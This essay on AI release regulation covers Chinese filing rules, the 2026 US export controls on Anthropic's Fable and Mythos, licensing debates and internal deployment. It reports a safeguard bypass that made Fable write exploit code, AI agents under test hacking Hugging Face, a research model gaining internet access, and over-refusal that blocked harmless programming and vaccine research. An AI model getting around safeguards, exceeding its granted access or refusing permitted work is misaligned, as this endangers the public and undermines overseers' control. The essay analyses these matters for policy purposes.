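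Governments could instead clarify how negligence law applies to those who modify models, or publish voluntary guidance. Either measure would help a hospital or bank that wants to modify a model responsibly, but neither would deter an anonymous uploader who intends harm.

The remaining option is to make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications, which Williams and colleagues expect will be necessary. They would add duties on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A developer that sells access can refuse dangerous training requests and test what customers' versions will do. A developer that publishes weights has no such control, so it would have to test the model on the assumption that somebody will remove every safeguard. If the model is too dangerous without them, the developer can prevent the harm only by not publishing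 the weights.

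## Government permission to release a model

In most countries a developer decides when to release a model, even if the law makes it test the model or publish documents first. China is the main exception, because a company there cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public until the authorities accept its filing. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to force one of the most capable models off the market, ten days after President Donald Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI.

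### How a Chinese chatbot gets approval

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Officials read that condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots. Companies, universities and research institutes that do not offer their models to the Chinese public are exempt.

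The filing requirement does not depend on the amount of training compute. A small company with a modest public chatbot must file, while the developer of the country's most capable model has no obligations under the Measures as long as only its own staff use it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company tests its model and training data, or pays a specialist to do so, and writes a security assessment.
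2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, with its user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials read the documents and try the service themselves. They can send the company away to correct faults.
4. The national CAC reviews the file. If it accepts the filing, it issues a number that the company must display to users.

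A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the provincial office. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee set pass marks for the tests in February 2024. A national standard that took the same approach replaced its document in November 2025. These were the main tests in the 2024 version:

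| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions chosen to provoke forbidden content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

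A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that will not discuss Chinese history or politics at all.

The committee listed 31 risks for the questions to cover. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include subverting state power, damaging the country's image and spreading obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

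These tests mostly check a model's answers and measure little of what it can do. The committee urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help to write malware or make biological weapons, but set no test or pass mark for any of these. A model that could break into a power company's network would pass if it answered the sampled questions acceptably. Because each question is asked separately, the tests, like Apple's app reviews, would probably also miss a companion chatbot that gradually becomes possessive.

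The CAC published separate draft rules for AI companions in December 2025 and took comments until late January 2026. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A service would need a security assessment when it launched and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores would have to check that companion apps had completed the assessment and filing.

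China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on synthetic content and an invisible one in the file's data. Under the same rules, app stores already have to ask whether a submitted app generates content with AI and, if so, check the company's labelling materials. This is much easier than judging a chatbot's conduct, because the store only has to compare documents with a published rule.

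The stores have strong control over which apps reach users in China because users have few alternatives. Google Play does not operate there, and the state blocks many foreign websites, so a rejected app loses far more of its audience than Talkie lost when Apple removed it. Officials can use the same barriers to block a chatbot that gives an honest account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as easily as one that undresses people in photographs.

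The procedure is officially a filing, which suggests that a company merely notifies the state. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the procedure became a licensing regime when regulators started withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. The institute warns that if the White House vetted models before release, it could gain similar leverage over American companies, since it would control their access to revenue.

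### The order of 2 June

Some American officials had publicly compared their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, created a milder system.

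The order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose these partners together. Hospitals, banks and utilities could then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

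A classified test can measure a model's danger more directly than training compute does, but the developer may not learn the result until the model is nearly ready.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use that part of the order to impose such requirements, but they keep any power they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted ten days later.

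### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring within a country either model to a foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents.

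Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, but not to serve her colleague with a green card. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American citizens. The letter did not affect its other models.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
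| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected security partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign persons; Anthropic disables it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners, with their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

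The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

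Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, disabling Fable did not keep this particular capability from anyone. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the tests did not resolve another reasonable concern officials had. Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, so a wider bypass could have given the public much stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that no tester had found such a bypass, but conceded that somebody probably would.

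The controls led Anthropic to train a new filter within two and a half weeks. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extremely strong. Ofcom, by comparison, had not reached a provisional decision about X nine months after opening its investigation. The American process was faster, but every customer lost access to the product while officials and the company negotiated.

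*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. These terms work much like a conditional licence, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

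The episode also alarmed governments whose citizens use American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for Europe to develop its own AI.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

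Access to Fable is difficult to treat as an export because a customer receives its answers, not the model. The weights stay on American servers, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is also transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

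The export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a foreign laboratory can distil the model by collecting enough of its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unpersuasive because the same rules do not count giving a foreigner a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can recover the source code from it. The comparison is sound, although distilling a model has become a much more common commercial practice than the rules' drafters could have expected.

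Another problem was that one of the two legal provisions Commerce chose concerned military intelligence agencies in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia. The letter required the same permission for foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians with no connection to intelligence work. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

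### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now licenses frontier models, although no law authorises it to. The centre, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, accepts that no single step created such a system and bases its case on the sequence of events. After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

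OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it. The company probably would not have accepted the delay so readily if Anthropic's newest products had not become unavailable two weeks earlier.

The administration responds that participation is voluntary, as section 3(c) provides, and that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the action before a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). Members asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. Kessler would not confirm the call and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

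Another part of the testimony supports the centre's case. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary route.

Both descriptions are partly right. For 18 days, Anthropic literally needed a licence, whereas no law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But a company that expects the government to disable its product will usually ask first. Similarly, in Judge AliKhan's view, an ordinary broadcaster would speak less freely under threat of losing its licence. The informal arrangement is in some ways harder on companies than a formal one. An applicant for a licence knows the criteria, gets a decision and can challenge a refusal, but a developer that agrees to an official's request has no decision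 to challenge in court.

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August. The government decided not to publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes the worry that developers outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

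The hacking test has good reason to be secret because its contents could help attackers, but that reason does not apply to how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a company can object. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might never find out if it did. The Center also points out that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk. But it concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

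The framework also leaves out open models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Under these criteria, a company that can monitor its users and withdraw its model must expect a review, but a company that publishes its weights need not, even though it can never recall them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says a voluntary system was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is a practical reason to leave out foreign open models, but it does not explain why an American developer of a powerful open model should escape review.

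### Giving the power a legal basis

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power over Fable, but it supports such a power in principle. In its June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were the Republicans John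 Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

A company that needs a licence to release a model must wait for approval, so an understaffed agency delays every release. If the government has only a power to block releases, the company can go ahead unless officials object in time, and an understaffed agency lets dangerous models through. A blocking power suits an industry in which most new models are probably safe enough to release, provided that officials see each model early enough to object. Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, which would help officials see them in time.

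Court review would be a large improvement on a private letter, but its value depends on how quickly courts rule. If a court took six months, a wrongly blocked model might be out of date by the time its developer won. A law could reduce the damage by making each block expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. The Center for American Progress has a similar proposal, which would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. The bills it calls early attempts include the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders to restrict a model.

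### The general case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argue that dangerous developers will not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres and extend that monitoring as training became cheaper. They note that the cost of training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. On their account, licensing the most powerful models would delay the problem by a few years at most.

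Later figures broadly support them. At the rental price and rate of progress used earlier, matching a model that cost $140 million to train would cost $14 million after 27 months and $1.4 million after four and a half years. Few organisations can spend $14 million unnoticed, but thousands could spend $1.4 million. Distillation can make the interval much shorter. But a short delay can still help against hacking, so the June order's early access for defenders makes sense even if similar models become common within a year.

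The other objection is that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect several harms from that. If thousands of products run on one model, they share its security flaws, and a job applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected by every employer. The few developers would also decide what chatbots may discuss, influence users' opinions, and gain power over the regulators.

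China's experience supports only part of this argument. Its market has more than 600 filed services and is hardly a monopoly, so a licence to release a product can leave plenty of competitors if small companies can afford the tests. But the system has limited acceptable speech, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared concentration would, with the state imposing the limits itself.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that the commission's more than three million spectrum licences were meant to serve the public but had come to protect the companies that held them. Broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop their duties. The licences also kept out competitors, and the resulting profits gave the holders political influence. Altman had asked Congress for a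 licensing agency in 2023, and Wheeler warned that a licence would be a "golden ticket" for the companies that got one.

Spectrum licensing is an imperfect comparison because AI models do not compete for scarce frequencies, so a regulator could license every developer that met the standard. The remaining risk is that the standard would be so expensive or vague that only companies with large legal departments could meet it.

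Wheeler's other example, pirate radio, is harder to dismiss. The FCC sends out vans to trace pirate stations, one of which consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An unlicensed open model would be harder to find because it gives off no radio signal and can run on an offline computer.

Wheeler would instead create a new agency to set and enforce standards for the effects of all AI, whoever made it. The agency would follow the FCC's approach to electronic products such as the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which had to meet limits on radio interference whatever its design. But this is closer to licensing than Wheeler suggests, since manufacturers must have radio-emitting products authorised before selling them. The system is tolerable because the limits are public and a laboratory can measure whether a toy meets them.

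### The general case for licensing

Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, defends licences in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), published by the legal site Lawfare. Smith argues that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to rely on penalties afterwards, so the state should impose conditions beforehand.

Smith would consider licences at up to three points. In the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The licences would require the data centre to be secure and the developer to test the model during training and watch for misuse after release. A licence for release alone would come too late if a foreign government had already stolen the model from a poorly protected data centre. China's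 filing system has this gap, and so do the parts of the American framework that companies and officials have described.

Smith acknowledges most of the risks critics raise. Excessive requirements could entrench a few powerful companies, and an agency without technical expertise could miss real threats. Officials would have to react quickly to new developments, and most people with the necessary skills work in industry or universities. Smith considers whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency should do the work. Commerce has since gained testing experience through its AI centre, but its handling of Fable also shows how a department can act when its power is vague and it has no duty to consult.

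The harder problem is deciding what a developer must prove about a model. Smith would grant a release licence only if the developer showed that the model behaves safely, but admitted that evaluation methods were in their infancy. Anthropic wrote of the June controls that no company can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that applying a similar standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. A licensing authority would therefore have to judge how much harm a bypass makes possible.

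Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score each bypass of a model's safeguards on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first point if weaker models could do the same work. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so an authority would need to set the passing score itself and test the models independently. It would also need to repeat the tests after release, because a bypass unknown on the day of approval can be widely known online a week later.

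## Which harms each kind of rule reaches

Requiring a licence to release a model can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not stop someone from stealing the model before release or using a small model to fake a voice for fraud. Every other kind of rule has gaps too. The table compares the rules on eight harms.

"Prevented" means the rule requires someone who can stop the harm to do so before anyone suffers it. "Caught afterwards" means an authority or a victim can respond once the harm has begun. "Missed" means the rule does not apply or makes little difference. Each mark assumes that companies obey the rule, and is based on the strictest version that any country will have in force by 1 January 2027. The policies of app stores and model hosts count as rules, but proposals do not.

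| Harm | Developer laws | Broadcast and telephone rules | App stores | Duties on platforms and sellers | Model hosts and cloud providers | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake advertisement on television | Missed | Caught afterwards | Missed | Caught afterwards | Missed | Missed |
| Cloned-voice robocall | Missed | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Companion app that sexualises a child | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
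| Undressing app | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Caught afterwards | Prevented |
| Help with a pathogen from a paid service | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Caught afterwards | Missed | Caught afterwards |
| The same help from a modified open-weight model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Theft of unreleased weights | Caught afterwards | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
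| Harm caused by a model inside its developer | Caught afterwards | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

No kind of rule prevents more than two of the eight harms, and four of the harms have no rule that prevents them.

### The less obvious marks

A television station can refuse to air an outside group's deepfake, but only if someone there recognises it in time. Otherwise the regulator or the person depicted has to act after the broadcast. Broadcast rules would miss a deepfake in an American candidate's own advertisement, because the station must run it.

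The robocall counts as prevented because a carrier can check a customer's right to use a number before it connects thousands of calls. Lingo Telecom failed to make this check for the fake Biden calls. This classification does not cover a one-off call in a cloned voice from an ordinary mobile phone.

For the companion app, both "prevented" marks depend on Australia's codes and on Apple's age check for adult-rated apps there. The marks assume compliance, which is a large assumption because Reuters found little sign of it a week before the codes took effect. In most other countries, the child's family can only complain or sue.

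Developer laws do not reach companion apps even when one company trains the model and runs the app, as MiniMax does with Talkie. California's law concerns catastrophes, and the EU's heavier duties begin at a level of training compute that a companion app's model does not need.

The undressing app has the most "prevented" marks because its basic function is harmful. A reviewer can expose it with one test photograph, the EU and Britain ban it outright, and a Chinese official who tried it would probably refuse the filing. All three methods need an identifiable maker, so they do little about an anonymous website.

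A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and can filter its answers. The EU requires developers above its threshold to reduce such risks. China's filing tests have no passing score for biological weapons, so the mark for permission to release is based on the American export letter, which took Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Liability gets the same mark, but it would do little about an epidemic whose damages no defendant could pay.

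Cloud providers score poorly because the law does not yet require most of what researchers want from them. The four roles that Heim and colleagues propose would raise the providers' score on theft of model weights.

None of these rules reaches an open-weight model once someone has removed its safeguards. That person may be anonymous, a host cannot recall copies already downloaded, and the American review framework excludes open models. The EU could make a developer reduce the danger before publishing the weights, but only if the model crosses the threshold or the Commission designates it, and only if the developer fears a European fine. This lack of coverage matters more as open models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's open models are closing the country's capability gap with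 the United States.

### Context and capability

Much of this pattern depends on how much a company must know about the circumstances to recognise a harm. *Mapping AI Policy* calls a harm context-dependent if the same output can be harmful in one setting and innocent in another. For example, a comedian can use a cloned presidential voice in an obvious joke, but using the same voice in phone calls to voters two days before a primary is fraud. The developer cannot tell these uses apart because its model generates the voice the same way in both. The phone carrier has a better chance because it can check the caller.

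Other harms follow from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or what reason they give. A working recipe for a more contagious virus is dangerous in almost any stranger's hands. A company near the start of the supply chain can withhold that ability without studying each customer. Curl and Rozenshtein count data suppliers as upstream and developers as downstream, but the same reasoning applies all along the chain. A developer knows less about a particular conversation than the deployer does, but far more than a chip maker does.

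Upstream rules are less precise. A restriction on chips affects weather forecasters as well as weapon designers, and a model that refuses detailed questions about virology also refuses vaccine researchers. Suppose 10,000 scientists ask a chatbot such questions each month, along with two people who want a weapon. Refusing everybody turns away 5,000 scientists for each dangerous user. That may be worth it if a single success could kill thousands of people, but clearly not if the worst outcome were a phishing email. Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem in June, when the filter that brought Fable back also interrupted harmless programming.

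A company further down the chain can be more selective, for example by answering only customers who work at a known laboratory. It then has to verify customers' identities and monitor how they use the product, which costs money and reduces their privacy. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the companies expected to do this may lack the resources or the incentive.

They concede that harms wholly independent of context are rare, and their clearest example is sexual imagery of children. This example fits the table badly. Such an image is harmful whoever makes it, so the principle favors regulating developers, yet developer laws miss undressing apps and app stores stop them.

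This is partly because developer laws apply to models based on their training compute, which has little to do with the ability to make images. The ability is also hard to isolate, because a model that can draw nude adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two. The developer could still do a great deal by filtering its training images or refusing to edit photographs of real people, as xAI eventually did in part with Grok. The principle therefore identifies a company that could act, but the main developer laws place no duty on it.

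Whether an intimate image of an adult is harmful depends on whether that person consented, which neither the developer nor the app store can tell. The Take It Down Act relies on the person depicted, who does know, to report the image, so it works only after publication.

The principle fails more thoroughly when a model causes harm inside the company that developed it. The danger depends heavily on context, such as which systems the model can change and whether anyone reviews its work. The principle relies on someone downstream who knows this context, but nobody is downstream here because the developer is also the deployer and the user.

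### Theft of unreleased weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The stolen copy resembles an open-weight model with one unknown user. App stores don't list it, hosting services don't store it, and platforms don't receive complaints about it. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, people outside it may never learn that the copy exists.

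DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in about an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the relevant servers to ten megabits per second, copying them would take more than six days, giving its security staff a chance to notice.

Only the developer, or a cloud provider that stores the weights for it, can take that kind of precaution. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the security of unreleased weights among the subjects that a safety framework must cover under SB 53. However, the law lets the company choose its protections, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the company may redact its published framework to protect cybersecurity. The redaction is sensible, since a detailed description would help a thief,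 but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the protection is.

Reporting comes too late to stop the copying. Even the 72 hours that the federal FRONTIER Act would allow is about 48 times as long as the fast copy takes. Reporting is still useful because officials can warn the likely targets, and a developer that must report a theft has more reason to prevent one.

### Models that only the developer uses

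Developers commonly use a model themselves before they sell it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and finds signs of internal use before release in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

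Those two months matter because employees often use these models under looser conditions than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also read the company's private code, write to parts of it, start training runs and direct other models. A customer's chatbot normally has none of these permissions. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous inside the company than outside it, even though the company trusts its own staff more than strangers.

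Researchers worry most about the use of AI in AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A model with a hidden flaw or aim could pass it on to a successor it helped design, and the people checking the work might be relying on the same model. Using AI for AI research could also give a company a great deal of power before any government or competitor knew.

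Events in 2026 showed that these concerns apply to existing models:

- On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models.
- In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.
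- OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.
- In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an expert's view that what happens inside these companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

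A rule at the point of distribution would not yet have applied to any of these models, because none had reached a distributor. The clearest case is the cryptographic finding, which a criminal or foreign government with the same ability could have kept secret, leaving app stores and hosts with nothing to inspect. The companies reported the finding to the US government and consulted officials about what to publish and when.

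METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why the usual approach to product safety does not fit AI models. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys happen before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but an unreleased model can hurt people who will never be customers.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice a problem with an internal model. Journalists found out how Talkie spoke to children because the children's mothers could read the conversations, and campaigners could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model has no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test it. Information comes out only if the company or an employee provides it.

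OpenAI has responded with its own controls. It now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. These precautions are useful, and a company that looks for problems will find more of them. But voluntary controls depend on the company's willingness to keep them when a competitor is ahead.

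### Which developer laws cover internal use

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large frontier developers, if the model has a link to New York | The same, and a disclosure statement from each developer |
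| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, but no court has settled it | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | In part, since its ban applies only to release outside the company | Code, data and weights, on request |
| China's Interim Measures | No, if only the developer's staff use the model | Nothing |

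California and New York go furthest in covering internal use. Kwon and Casper show that both states require a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must also review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively." A company could count both a model that ten engineers consult every day and one that writes most of its code, or it could decide that neither counts until it has finished its experiments.

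A developer that starts using a model the day after filing a quarterly summary might not describe that model for another three months. If the model followed METR's average, the company would have released it a month before that description. Between summaries, engineers can train the model on new company data every day and connect it to more tools, and the company decides when the changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper note that regulators don't get the underlying test results, and that neither state law provides an independent way to check the summaries.

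The EU's AI Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer places a model on the market. Under recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market, unless the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect anyone's rights.

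A company's engineers might use an unreleased model to write training code for its next commercial one. The company could call this an internal process, but a regulator could reply that the work is essential to the product the company will sell. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in regular use. Pistillo finds the argument for coverage based on recital 97 the most persuasive but considers the question open. Even if the Act applies, the code of practice ties its detailed model reports to placing a model on the market, so Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a general framework until an incident occurs.

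The federal Risk Evaluation Act would let the government demand a model's weights, but officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. Officials can learn from New York's disclosure statements which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are using. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at the plant. California relies partly on protecting employees who report problems, which helps only if an employee recognises the danger and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

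### The argument for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the focus on developers is misplaced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, so they favour many layers of defence, of which making models behave well is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected layer. Banks that verify payments, hospitals that can work through a cyberattack and laboratories that can develop vaccines quickly protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

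Their view follows from an earlier argument by Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model. A phishing email and a genuine marketing email may contain the same sentences, so inspecting the model cannot establish whether it is safe. The longer version, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects also depended on how people used them.

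When the group asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If that result holds, fears that a developer will soon automate its own research in secret are premature. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is improving rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as breaking a code. An unreleased model could therefore endanger people outside the company even if it is not good at research.

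The cryptographic discovery supports both sides. Governments and companies have to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, which is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues want. The change will protect them against a stolen model, an open model or a foreign laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But defenders got a head start only because two developers tested their models before release and told the government what they had found. Without information from developers, defenders may learn of a new kind of attack only after someone has been attacked.

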